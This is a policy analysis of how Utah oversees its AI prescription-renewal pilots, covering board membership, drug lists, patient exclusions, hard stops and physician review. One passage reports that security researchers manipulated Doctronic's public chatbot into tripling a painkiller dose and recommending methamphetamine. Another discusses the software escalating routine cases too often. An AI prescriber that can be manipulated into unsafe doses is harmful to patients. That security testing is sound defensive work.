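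The board had little guidance to work with when it held a two-hour session on AI alone on 18 June, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The Federation of State Medical Boards, the national association of such boards, told members that its guidance covered AI as a tool that assists a provider, and that it had written none for AI that acts autonomously. James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, complained that the discussion had started with how to do this and skipped whether to do it. Smith asked whether the board even had the authority to propose a working group.

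The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that the Medical Board AI Working Group now meets with it regularly and comments on proposals before approval, and that applicants must revise their plans in response to reviewers' combined feedback. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that he wanted to avoid any sense of infighting. He also needed the help, as the office used its slides for the board to request help evaluating about 40 new pilot proposals.

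Nolla Health's acne pilot was the first real test of the new relationship. HealthDay, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that Nolla was the first company to meet with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and that, as a result, a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Boyd said that board members had helped develop the pilot.

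That is a large change in six months, and it took no new law. The board's influence therefore depends on the goodwill of two agencies, whose directors still make the final decision and could leave the board out of the next pilot. HealthDay does not report whether the chosen physician can stop prescriptions or only report problems. Hooper Lundy & Bookman's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) suggests that Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which have similar programmes, may see a similar dispute.

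### Why an overseer might leave clinicians off

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute suspects physicians of economic self-interest, and the North Carolina dental case shows how such self-interest can distort a board's decisions. Dentists on the board earned money from teeth-whitening, and non-dentists had begun to offer it for less. Most of the complaints that led the board to act were about the low prices, and few warned of harm to customers. The board still sent at least 47 letters ordering the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop.

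The incentive is less direct for prescription renewals. Many American practices charge nothing for a renewal between visits, and physicians often resent the paperwork, but they earn money from the appointments that a renewal request can prompt. Smith, a family physician, told the Associated Press that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed. That is a good clinical reason for an appointment, even though he is also paid for it. An overseer could test this reason without guessing at his motives by counting how often such visits lead to a change of treatment.

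Some of the board's supporters have no such income to protect. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) wrote to Boyd in May to back the call for a suspension. People who are not clinicians have interests too. The AI Office's partial list of its healthcare advisers includes a partner in a venture capital firm and the chief executive of a health technology company. The Cicero Institute's founder, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded the AI software company Palantir. Disclosure and recusal are the usual remedies for such conflicts, and they would work for clinicians too. An overseer could also choose retired or salaried clinicians who would lose nothing if patients made fewer appointments.

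A stronger reason to doubt a board of physicians is that its members may not understand the software. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers tricked Doctronic's system into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The researchers said flaws persisted after they alerted the company. They used the company's public chatbot, and Utah's renewal service has some separate safeguards, so their results do not show that a patient could obtain such a prescription. But they found the flaws by attacking the software, a skill that medical training does not teach.

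Physicians may be unprepared to judge whether a pilot has enough cases to detect a rare error, or whether a company has left difficult cases out of its figures. The board therefore needs engineers and statisticians, but this is not a reason to exclude clinicians unless it has too few seats for all of them.

Speed is another concern. Boyd warned in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026) that regulators can get stuck, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah’s AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) blames rules written before AI for slowing useful applications, especially in healthcare. The Medical Licensing Board does move slowly, normally meeting about every two months, and it spent roughly an hour of its May meeting on physicians under probation. If it reviewed five AI proposals per meeting, 40 would take 16 months.

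That calculation is a good reason not to send every proposal to the full board. It is a much weaker reason to leave clinicians out, because a small panel that included some could meet every week. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after about seven months, so a few more weeks of review at the start would have done patients little harm.

Perhaps the best argument for leaving clinicians off the board is that the office can consult them anyway and choose the right specialists each time. A cardiologist can comment on heart drugs, a psychiatrist on Legion Health's antidepressants and a dermatologist on Nolla's acne creams. Two or three permanent members could not cover all these specialties. The 12 advisers on the office's partial list include five people with medical degrees, a pharmacist and a physician assistant, so the office has access to clinical advice.

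An official who consults clinicians also decides whom to ask, what to ask them and what to do with the answers. In Doctronic's case, the public learned only in general terms that there were medical reviewers, and did not learn what they concluded. Consultation deserves more trust when the office publishes the advice it received and how it responded.

### Why clinicians might need a vote

A renewal request can be the first sign that a condition is getting worse, as the American College of Physicians told the board in June. An overseer without clinical training may not know which requests to worry about.

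Suppose a patient has taken the same dose of lisinopril for years, reports no side effects and has recently developed kidney disease. A physician would want to know the patient's latest potassium level, because lisinopril can raise potassium and damaged kidneys are worse at removing the excess. Someone without medical training may think the renewal is routine.

A consultant could warn the office about potassium once, and engineers could turn the warning into a hard stop without a vote. A permanent member is more useful for hazards nobody thought to ask about. Someone who reads the reports every month might notice, for example, that the software keeps renewing inhalers for patients who use them much too often, a sign of poorly controlled asthma. The consultant who approved the original list wouldn't see those reports unless the office sent them.

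Clinicians miss things too. The American College of Physicians itself warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendations too readily. Smith pointed out in May that the software can only be as good as the information it receives, and that a patient may leave out part of their medical history. Patients do this with doctors too, although a doctor may have the record or notice something in the examination room. These are reasons to test the judgement of the board's clinicians as well as the software's.

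Legitimacy matters because the system depends on people outside the AI Office. Pharmacists must accept the prescriptions, and physicians will later treat the same patients. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, told KUER that the state had sidelined experts and that moving too fast could damage public trust and contribute to a backlash against AI. He wants Utah to suspend and redesign the pilot. The state can reply that it also has democratic legitimacy, since an elected legislature created the AI Office and did not require it to consult the board. That answers the charge that the office acted unlawfully, but it is less likely to persuade a pharmacist who is unsure whether to fill the prescription.

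Accountability is a weaker argument for giving clinicians seats on the board than it first appears. Physicians can lose their licences for prescribing carelessly, but voting on a public board does not make them the prescriber. A seat does give the public a named clinician who approved the arrangement and can explain why, which Doctronic's anonymous reviewers did not provide.

The state took one day to refuse, which is good evidence that officials can ignore advice when they want to. By the May meeting, however, Boyd was describing changes the office had made since the board raised its concerns, and the working group and Nolla's physician followed. The board did influence policy without a vote, but only after a public quarrel and national press coverage. A sensible system should not need those each time a physician spots a problem.

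Officials need some freedom to reject advice, if only because advisers disagree. A duty to explain each rejection in writing would preserve that freedom and make it harder to abuse. The directors partly met this standard in their letter of 21 April. They explained why they were continuing the pilot, but not why they had not adopted some of the reviewers' suggestions.

### How established bodies choose their members

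American research ethics boards decide whether studies on people may go ahead. Under the federal rules, each board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A board normally cannot vote on a study unless a non-scientist is present. It can invite outside specialists, but they don't vote, and members with a conflict of interest can only provide information. The institution's managers may block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot overrule a rejection.

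Two of these rules would suit an AI prescriber. An overseer could require a clinician to be present for certain votes, as an ethics board requires a non-scientist. It could also let officials act alone to stop a pilot, but not to loosen its checks.

Data monitoring committees review ongoing clinical trials and can recommend stopping one that is harming patients. According to FDA guidance from 2006, most consist of clinicians from the relevant specialties and at least one biostatistician. Judging an AI pilot's monthly results is similar work, and it would be odd to do it with only one of these two kinds of expertise. The committees can usually only advise the trial's sponsor, but sponsors have strong reasons to listen, since ignoring a safety warning could ruin the trial and their standing with the FDA. A state office that runs its own pilots faces less pressure to follow such advice.

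Britain's General Medical Council, which licenses and disciplines doctors, shows the risk of giving a profession too many seats on the board that oversees it. In the early 2000s the council had about 100 members, most of them doctors. A public inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 patients, criticised the council in 2004 for putting doctors' interests ahead of patients'. The government later ended the doctors' majority, and a 2013 reform left the council with six doctors and six lay members. Doctors still contribute their expertise to the three-person tribunals that hear cases against doctors, which must include at least one doctor and one lay person.

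Two of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board are public members, while the Federation of State Medical Boards has recommended that at least a quarter of a board's members come from the public. Adding public members would partly address the complaint about self-interest, but it is unclear how much they would change decisions.

Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen studied American medical licensing boards from 1993 to 2003 in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010). Boards disciplined doctors more often if they were larger, had more staff or were organisationally independent of the state government. Public oversight made no apparent difference. The study is an imperfect guide to AI prescribing, because more discipline isn't always better discipline, and lay people on a board of doctors are in a different position from doctors on a board of AI specialists.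 Still, it suggests that giving clinicians seats may not achieve much by itself. A clinician who attends one meeting a month, with no staff and no access to cases, may add little to oversight.

### Which tasks need clinical judgement

An overseer has several jobs, some of which have little to do with medicine. But people who disagree about board membership often treat oversight as a single job.

| Task | Main skill | Clinician's part |
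|---|---|---|
| Choosing drugs, eligible patients and hard stops | Clinical | Decides, with a pharmacist |
| Rating the harm that a wrong renewal could cause | Clinical | Decides |
| Investigating an injury to a patient | Clinical and software | Judges whether the drug caused it |
| Checking whether an update has changed the system's decisions | Software and statistics | Supplies difficult test cases |
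| Calculating how many cases a trial needs | Statistics | Says which errors matter most |
| Testing security, identity checks and record-keeping | Software | None |
| Checking reports, insurance and disclosures | Legal and administrative | None |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable for easier access | No profession's speciality | One voice among several |

Utah has not always divided the work this way. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that when Doctronic's software and its supervising clinicians disagreed, the company analysed the cases and rated their medical risk using a published framework. No reported case was rated above "minor-to-moderate". The framework makes the ratings more consistent, but somebody still has to judge what might have happened to each patient, and an outside clinician would be most useful in making that judgement.

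In April the state invited the Medical Licensing Board to look at how often the software agreed with physicians and how often it escalated cases. A statistician could calculate both figures without a physician's help. The board could contribute more by reading the cases in which the software and the physician disagreed, and a sample of those in which they agreed, since both might have made the same mistake.

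The last task in the table is the hardest to assign. Clinicians can estimate how many people might suffer internal bleeding if the software renews blood thinners, and how many might have a stroke if their prescriptions lapse. But they have no special authority to decide how many avoidable bleeds are worth a shorter wait or a $4 price. Patients with expired prescriptions, rural residents and people who have suffered from side effects also have relevant views on that tradeoff, so a board made up only of clinicians would be as unsuitable for this decision as one made up only of AI specialists.

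### Consultation, seats, a veto or a joint panel

**Consultation** is Utah's current arrangement, and it is stronger now than when Doctronic's pilot opened. It is fast and cheap, and it lets the office bring in the right specialist for each drug. To be credible, it would require the office to publish the reviewers' names, their recommendations and its response to each recommendation. If the office had done this in 2025, the public would know whether anyone objected to the two drugs it later removed.

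Reserved seats would guarantee that some clinicians see all the evidence and can dissent in public, but not that they have much influence. Two clinicians on a board of seven could lose every disputed vote by five to two, and the office could still cite their presence as proof of medical oversight. Letting these clinicians request individual cases, put items on the agenda and publish a minority opinion would make the seats more useful, and may matter more than the exact number of seats.

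If the Medical Licensing Board had held a clinical veto, it would have stopped Doctronic's pilot in the form it took. Eleven members wanted a suspension even though a physician was approving each renewal. Utah would then have learned very little about how the software performs, even though this phase posed fairly little danger to patients. Anyone with a veto has a reason to refuse too often, because they will be blamed if they approve a system that injures somebody, but few people will blame them if a patient has a stroke after a prescription runs out.

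Antitrust law would complicate a veto held by practising physicians. In the dental case, the Supreme Court said that the state's supervisor must review the substance of a board's decision, have the power to change it, and not compete in the same market. Utah could meet these conditions by letting the Licensing Division's director overrule the veto with written reasons. The veto would then in effect be advice, though rejecting it would be politically difficult.

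**A joint panel** would divide authority according to the tasks in the table. It might have two physicians, a pharmacist, a statistician, a software engineer and two public members. Ordinary decisions would need four of the seven votes. Adding a drug, weakening a hard stop or no longer requiring review before a prescription is issued would also need votes from at least two of the three clinicians, and the statistician would have to confirm that the data were sufficient. The AI Office's director could still act alone to pause a pilot at any hour. Members would sit out decisions about a company if they had a financial interest in it or its competitors.

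Such a panel is slower than consultation and could deadlock. It also needs people with scarce skills to spend many hours reading cases. Stephen Voss, a physician on the Utah board, asked in June how anyone would persuade clinicians to make time to evaluate AI, and the same problem applies to good engineers. The state could charge each applicant a fee and pay the members from it, so that no company pays its own reviewers directly.

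The joint panel looks like the best of the four options for Utah to have in place before any group of drugs moves to automated renewal. Until then, published consultation is probably enough, because physicians still approve every renewal. The state could start without new legislation if the AI Office and the Licensing Division agreed not to relax a pilot's checks without the panel's approval. The existing working group could supply the clinicians. It would need voting rules, access to individual cases and members from outside medicine, and the two directors would have to accept that it could refuse changes they propose.

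## Choosing which drugs and patients the system may handle

An overseer can prevent some harm before physicians review any cases by limiting which drugs the software may prescribe and to whom. If the software renews 10,000 prescriptions and gets 1% of them wrong, and reviewing physicians catch 80 of those 100 errors, 20 wrong prescriptions still reach patients. Probably nobody is harmed if all 20 are for the hay fever drug loratadine, but somebody could die if they are for flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. Taking flecainide off the list prevents the software from making errors with it, even when physicians are tired or no longer review each case. However, patients who take flecainide must then renew it the usual way and may run out.

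### Renewals or first prescriptions

Utah limits Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI to renewals. By the time a patient needs a renewal, they have usually taken the drug long enough for an allergy or an intolerable side effect to appear. A first prescription lacks that evidence, and software that issues one can also get the diagnosis wrong. For these reasons, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets tighter limits for Nolla Health than for the other three companies.

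Not every drug becomes safer the longer a patient takes it, though. Long-term prednisone thins the bones, and a blood thinner that suited a patient last year may be dangerous now. According to HealthDay, Luis Wenus, Nolla's chief executive, argues that acne creams carry little risk because their most likely side effects are redness, dryness or peeling and some are available without a prescription. He has an interest in saying so, but he is right. Starting a new patient on azelaic acid cream is less risky than renewing an old prescription for a blood thinner, so the choice of drug matters more than whether the prescription is the first.

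### What is on the lists

When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed its contract with Doctronic, the company's formulary had 192 entries, from vitamin E and melatonin to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Legion Health's narrower list consists of psychiatric maintenance drugs. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) dates Legion's agreement to mid-March. Nolla's eight drugs are all creams and gels, among them tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Its software may not order any oral drug, including isotretinoin, which causes severe birth defects.

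Many of the drugs on Doctronic's list are sold over the counter, so its length alone doesn't make it dangerous. But a few others are odd choices for a renewal service. One is the painkiller ketorolac, which Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* lists under the brand name Toradol. American labelling limits ketorolac to five days in total because it can cause severe bleeding and kidney damage, but the shortest renewal under the contract is 30 days. Another is metoclopramide, a nausea drug whose label warns against taking it for more than 12 weeks because it can cause a permanent movement disorder. A single 90-day renewal exceeds that limit. The software may well refuse such requests if it follows clinical guidelines, but there is little point in listing a drug that it should almost never renew.

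Doctronic also excludes injectable drugs. This rules out insulin, which can lower blood sugar dangerously, but still allows glipizide and glimepiride, two diabetes tablets that can do the same. The rule is easy to enforce, but how a patient takes a drug is only loosely related to its risk.

The list includes levothyroxine, metformin and the diuretic spironolactone, whose users normally have blood tests at least once a year, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its May 2026 memorandum that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. The list does exclude warfarin, lithium and digoxin, which need frequent blood tests. But in the same memorandum, the office asked for laboratory results before Doctronic renews several listed drugs. The office also relied on the claimed exclusion when it decided how much of a patient's health record Doctronic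 needs to see, so the error weakens that decision too.

### The two drugs Utah removed

Before launch, Utah clinicians who reviewed the formulary persuaded the state to drop several drugs, which are not named in the memorandum. The office's FAQ lists two drugs removed since then, flecainide and butalbital, without giving a reason for either.

The memorandum partly explains why the office proposed removing flecainide and any other drugs of its class. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about heart rhythm drugs, and the office consulted clinical experts before making the proposal. The medical case against flecainide is strong. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its main results in 1991, 63 of 755 heart attack survivors who took flecainide or a similar drug died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. Flecainide can still be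 a good treatment for people with otherwise healthy hearts, but renewing it is risky because the patient's heart may no longer be healthy.

Butalbital is a barbiturate that manufacturers combine with acetaminophen and caffeine to treat headaches. It can cause dependence, and taking it often can lead to more headaches. Federal regulators have exempted this combination from the controlled-substance rules, which may be why it was on a list that excludes controlled substances. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promised on its page about the pilot that the AI would not handle "controlled or addictive substances", and somebody probably noticed that listing butalbital conflicted with this promise.

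The removals probably came at different times. Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board mention only one of them. On 10 June, five weeks after the memorandum, Doctronic's website still listed flecainide but no longer listed butalbital. Either the page was out of date or the software could still renew flecainide after the state's experts had advised against it. An overseer that can end a whole pilot without notice should also be able to remove one drug the same day.

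### Four drugs compared

Whether the system should handle a drug depends on what information it needs, whether the patient can supply that information, and what happens if it wrongly approves or refuses a prescription. These factors vary widely even among common heart and thyroid drugs.

| Drug | What to check at renewal | Tests normally needed | Can the patient report the danger? | Cost of a wrong renewal | Cost of a missed renewal |
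|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisinopril, for blood pressure | Blood pressure, pregnancy, facial swelling, new kidney disease | Potassium and kidney function, about yearly | Partly; high potassium often causes no symptoms | Dangerous heart rhythm; harm to a fetus | Blood pressure rises over days or weeks |
| Levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid | Symptoms, pregnancy, supplements that block absorption | Thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), about yearly | Poorly; tiredness and palpitations have many causes | Bone loss or an irregular heartbeat if the dose is too high | Little for some days, then symptoms slowly return |
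| Apixaban, to prevent clots | Bleeding, new medicines, planned surgery, age and weight | Kidney function and blood count, at least yearly | Often, but internal bleeding can be silent | Severe bleeding | Stroke; protection fades within days |
| Flecainide, for heart rhythm | New heart disease, fainting, interacting drugs | Electrocardiogram, potassium, kidney function | Not reliably; the first sign may be cardiac arrest | Sudden death | The abnormal rhythm may return within days |

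**Lisinopril** looks like a good candidate if the software has recent test results. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but Doctronic's system can't. That is true, but many patients own a blood pressure cuff, and the software could refuse to renew without a recent reading. Patients can't supply a potassium result themselves, because they don't measure potassium at home.

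For levothyroxine, one TSH result is a better guide to the dose than a long interview. Without it, questions about tiredness will miss some patients whose dose is too high. Software with access to the laboratory report could check the result and its date instantly, probably more reliably than a busy clinic. The drug stays in the body for weeks, so waiting a few days for a blood test does a patient little harm.

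**Apixaban** is much harder because wrongly renewing it and wrongly refusing to renew it are both serious mistakes. The AVERROES trial compared it with aspirin in 5,599 people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat, who were unsuitable for warfarin. Strokes and similar clots occurred at a rate of 1.6% a year on apixaban and 3.7% on aspirin. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, a one-month lapse causes about one extra stroke or clot for every 570 patients, even if they take aspirin in the meantime. A system that refuses whenever it is unsure would therefore injure people too.

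The right dose can also change without the patient feeling any different. For atrial fibrillation, the American label for apixaban halves the dose when a patient meets two of three conditions: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine, a measure of kidney function, of at least 1.5 mg/dL. Someone with high creatinine may therefore need half the dose from their 80th birthday. Doctronic's software is not allowed to change doses, so it has to escalate the case, but it can detect the need only if it has the creatinine result.

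The office proposed a fairly demanding protocol for apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. The software would ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned procedures, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any. The first supply would last 30 days. A physician would see the patient at about day 90 and twice a year after that, and every supply would require current laboratory values. The protocol seems about right, but it leaves out ticagrelor, another drug on the list that can cause serious bleeding.

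Flecainide is the easiest of the four drugs to exclude. Asking the patient questions can't replace an electrocardiogram, and a wrong renewal can kill without warning, while a missed one is usually less dangerous. If a patient runs out, Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency supply of a non-controlled drug the patient is currently taking, without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or in the quantity last dispensed. This rule also weakens the argument that AI must handle risky drugs to prevent gaps in treatment.

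### Which patients to exclude

The companies' agreements are less consistent about patients than about drugs. The state's summary of Legion's agreement and its FAQ on Nolla name specific conditions, while Doctronic's contract relies mostly on general language.

| Company | Patients outside the scope | Findings that send a case to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Anyone outside Utah or whose identity or prescription the system cannot verify | Complexity above set thresholds, conflicting information, possible complications from a medicine |
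| Legion Health | Unstable patients, those without a psychiatrist's treatment plan, those in a psychiatric hospital within the past year | Suicidality, mania, pregnancy, severe side effects |
| Nolla Health | Under-18s, severe acne, pregnancy or breastfeeding, weakened immunity, organ impairment | Poor results from treatment, or a need for drugs that aren't topical |

PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports Legion's rules on hospital stays and psychiatrists, and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports Nolla's rules on immunity. All three companies must also hand over any patient who asks for a human.

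Doctronic's list includes sertraline, an SSRI, and Legion also renews SSRIs. Legion's software can't renew a prescription for a patient who left a psychiatric hospital two months ago, but Doctronic's contract has no such rule. Doctronic's contract also sets no minimum age, although American labels warn that antidepressants can increase suicidal thinking in people under 25. Doctronic's software may well escalate such patients under its own criteria. An overseer should still write the rule on recent hospitalization into both contracts, because a patient turned away by one company can go to the other.

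Strict rules also exclude some of the people the pilots are meant to help. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy justified Legion's pilot by the shortage of mental health care, yet patients need a psychiatrist to qualify. Legion can save these patients an appointment, but it doesn't help people who have never been able to get one. This is a reasonable way to start, as long as people without access to a psychiatrist aren't counted among those who benefit.

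Companies will want to cover more drugs and patients later. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that he hopes to treat patients from age 13 and that the company is exploring birth control. Good results with acne creams in adults would be very weak evidence that the system can safely prescribe birth control pills, which can cause blood clots and are unsafe for some women with migraine or high blood pressure.

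### How long a patient may go without a visit

Doctronic's contract limits the number of renewals "based on the accepted standard of care" for each drug, but gives no figures. It also sets no limit on the time since the patient last saw a clinician. A patient who leaves an appointment with a year's supply of lisinopril, including refills, could go almost two years without a visit after four 90-day renewals, and about two and a half years after six.

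An overseer would do better to count the time since the last visit than the number of renewals. The office did this in part for the riskier drugs. Besides visits for blood thinners, it proposed that patients on long-term prednisone see a physician at day 60 and then every three months. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at day 90. The proposal doesn't cover hydrochlorothiazide, a closely related diuretic that can disturb the body's salt levels in the same way and appears in four entries on the list.

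If a patient must see a physician at day 90 and every six months afterwards, the software saves few appointments, and for some drugs it may save none. Doctronic and the state could then reasonably decide that apixaban is not worth including.

### Escalation triggers and hard stops

Some escalation triggers require judgement. Doctronic's software must decide, for instance, whether a case is too complex or whether a patient's account conflicts with the pharmacy record. A hard stop is a rule that applies without exception. If a patient reports that she is pregnant, the software can't renew lisinopril, however reassuring the rest of the conversation is. Ordinary code can enforce such a rule outside the language model, so a patient can't override it by arguing with the model. The AI Office now requires rules of this kind for future pilots that start treatments, and it would make sense to require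 them for renewals too.

Doctronic already uses some conventional software alongside its chatbot. According to its *Prescription refills*, it screens for interactions, allergies and contraindications through First Data Bank, a commercial drug database. Such a database is good at spotting interactions between drugs the patient is known to take, but it will miss one involving a daily aspirin that the patient bought at a supermarket and forgot to mention.

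Hard stops also produce false alarms. Many people on blood thinners bruise easily, so a question about unusual bruising will send some healthy patients to a physician. Boyd told the Associated Press that Doctronic had been too cautious so far, often escalating uncontroversial cases. Too much caution is the better mistake early on, as long as a physician answers quickly. A patient who goes without a blood thinner for a week while waiting for an answer could have a stroke. When a drug is dangerous to interrupt, a physician should approve a short supply for escalated patients who show no sign of immediate danger, to cover them while the case is open.

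The AI Office says it writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating fewer cases to physicians. This is hard to believe of a service that launched at $4 per renewal, because a few minutes of a physician's time costs more. Once the state stops monitoring each case, the company has a financial reason to cut the triggers for escalation. Listing the triggers in the contract and requiring the overseer to approve any change would limit that temptation.

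### What delegated renewals show

The American Medical Association warns that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", according to KSL. Critics argue that a patient's health changes between renewals and that the patient may not know which changes matter. Examples in the office's memorandum support their argument. A hospital may have stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data, or a patient on an SSRI may not mention a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

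Doctronic and the state reply that most renewals on a restricted list are low risk, that the software escalates the others, and that many clinics already approve requests from a queue with little individual review. The office adds that pharmacists and telehealth companies already renew prescriptions without full records. But it concedes that pharmacists can talk to patients in person and may remember them, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness.

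Physicians have delegated renewals to nurses and pharmacists for decades. In a typical American scheme, a clinic's physicians sign a protocol for each class of drug. The one for lisinopril might require a visit and potassium and kidney results from the past 12 months. A nurse who finds everything in order renews the prescription. If a test is overdue, the nurse asks the physician or authorises a short supply while the patient arranges the test. The nurse needs little discretion because most of the protocol consists of checking dates and figures in the patient's record.

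In Britain's National Health Service, a general practitioner authorises a drug for repeat prescription until a review date. Practice staff process requests until then, although a prescriber still signs each prescription. Under repeat dispensing, the doctor can authorise up to a year's supply in batches, and the pharmacist asks before each batch whether the patient's health or medicines have changed. At a medication review, a clinician checks whether the patient still needs each drug. National standards from 2001 called for a review at least yearly for people over 75, and every six months for those taking four or more medicines.

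In a randomised trial published in 2000, Christine Bond and colleagues tested pharmacist-managed repeat prescriptions with 3,074 Scottish patients. The pharmacists found side effects, interactions or problems with taking the medicine in 12.4% of the patients in their group. These problems were common enough to support the critics, but the trial also supports Doctronic, because the pharmacists found them by asking structured questions at each supply, which is roughly what the software does. The questions also saved money, because about two thirds of patients did not need everything on their prescription.

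Evidence on serious harm is thinner. Arnold Zermansky and colleagues had a pharmacist review the repeat medicines of older patients in a British trial of 1,188 people, published in 2001. The reviews led to more changes in treatment and lower drug costs. They had no detectable effect on hospital admissions or deaths, but a trial of that size could easily miss a rare fatal error. A 2016 Cochrane review pooled 46 studies of nurses and pharmacists who prescribe, and found that their patients' blood pressure, blood sugar and cholesterol were about as good as those of physicians' patients. Many of these prescribers could examine people and adjust doses, so the result doesn't transfer directly to software that can do neither.

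The review reached no conclusion about side effects or the use of resources because the studies reported them too inconsistently. The large savings in practice time that British officials expect from repeat dispensing are projections rather than measured results. There is also reason to doubt that most requests are simple. In a study of four British practices that Deborah Swinglehurst and colleagues published in 2011, receptionists treated more than half of repeat requests as exceptions, usually because the drug, dose or timing differed from the patient's list. Many of these mismatches were administrative, but someone still had to sort them out.

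These schemes differ from Doctronic's mainly in access to the patient's record. A nurse can see when the patient last had a potassium test, whereas Doctronic's contract lets the software rely on what the patient remembers. The AI Office considered requiring either the patient's existing record or a free telehealth visit before any renewal, recommending both but letting patients decline, or changing nothing. It recommended the second option. It expected a strict requirement to add little safety, because it believed the formulary already left out the drugs for which a full record matters most. It also thought the softer rule was comparable to several ordinary ways of renewing prescriptions, and it wanted the data the pilot would produce, including patients' reasons for declining. One drawback it saw in a strict requirement was that people without a regular doctor would lose access. One estimate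 in the memorandum puts this group at 22.1% of Utah adults.

That is a good reason not to demand records from everyone, but the office could have set different rules for different drugs. Nobody needs a blood test to renew loratadine. For lisinopril, levothyroxine and other drugs whose safety depends on a test, the overseer could require a recent result before each renewal and let patients without a doctor get the test through Doctronic's own physicians. Those patients would wait a few days longer for their first renewal, with a short supply to cover the gap.

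## Organising physician review in early deployment

Suppose Doctronic's software recommends renewing a patient's lisinopril, and the physician reviewing the case phones her. She tells him that a hospital diagnosed her with kidney disease last month, which she forgot to mention to the software. He holds the renewal until she has had a potassium test. His call protected her, but it is unclear how the pilot should count the case, because the recommendation was reasonable given what she had told the software, and a physician who only read the file would have agreed with it.

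Physicians who review an AI prescriber's early decisions stop wrong prescriptions from reaching patients and supply the agreement figures that the state will use to decide whether to relax the checks. An arrangement that suits one of these jobs can be poor for the other. Reviewers should have all the help available when protecting a patient, including the software's warnings, a colleague's opinion and the patient's phone number, but when measuring the software they should judge each case before seeing its answer. The cases used for measurement should also be a fair sample of everything the software decides, including refusals and the routine hay fever renewals that busy physicians would rather skip.

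Utah's agreements specify how many cases physicians must read. They are much vaguer about how physicians should read them, which may matter as much.

### Before issue, after issue or by sample

A physician can completely stop a wrong renewal only by reviewing it before it is issued. This makes patients wait, and because physicians block the renewals they think are wrong, nobody finds out whether those renewals would have hurt anyone.

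Reviewing prescriptions after they are issued can measure agreement just as well, but it protects patients less the longer the review is delayed. A physician who reads the case within hours may be able to contact the pharmacy before the patient collects the drug. The state told the Medical Licensing Board that this review would come "soon" after issue, but Doctronic's contract sets no deadline. At Nolla Health, according to HealthDay, a physician will review the cases weekly. If prescriptions are issued evenly through the week, they will wait three and a half days for review on average, and many patients will have started the azelaic acid cream by then. That delay is acceptable for azelaic acid but would be far too long for a blood thinner.

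Accounts of Doctronic's second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare describes a check on 10% of cases, whereas the contract requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. A 10% sample can reveal a common fault, but it does little to protect individual patients because it leaves nine out of ten wrong renewals unread. If the software wrongly renewed one prescription in 200, five out of 1,000 renewals would be wrong, and a random sample of 100 would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them.

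Neither the contract nor Utah's published results give the time a physician spends on each renewal, so it can only be estimated as a range, using times from other clinical work. Daniel Murphy and colleagues reported in 2012 that American primary care clinicians received about 56 inbox alerts a day and spent about 49 minutes on them, or 52 seconds each, which is a plausible time for a hurried approval. The high end comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave 50 physicians written diagnostic cases. Those who could use a language model took a median of 519 seconds per case, probably more than a simple renewal needs.

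| Form of review | What it can prevent | What it can measure | Physician hours per 1,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before issue | Any wrong renewal the reviewer spots | Agreement on every decision | 14 to 144 |
| After issue | Further doses, if someone calls the patient quickly | Agreement on every decision, and what happened to patients | 14 to 144, plus calls |
| Sample of 10% | A fault that would otherwise continue | Agreement, roughly; rare errors hardly at all | 1.4 to 14 |

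The range matters because Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at launch. Assuming a physician costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds of review, so a company would lose money on a careful reading of a complicated case. It can treat that loss as an investment during a short first phase, but it has a reason to keep reviews quick and end them early.

### Company physicians or independent ones

Doctronic's own physicians review its software's decisions, with good reason. They can contact the patient through the company's service, they learn where the software tends to go wrong, and they can answer quickly, while an outsider might take days to get access to a case.

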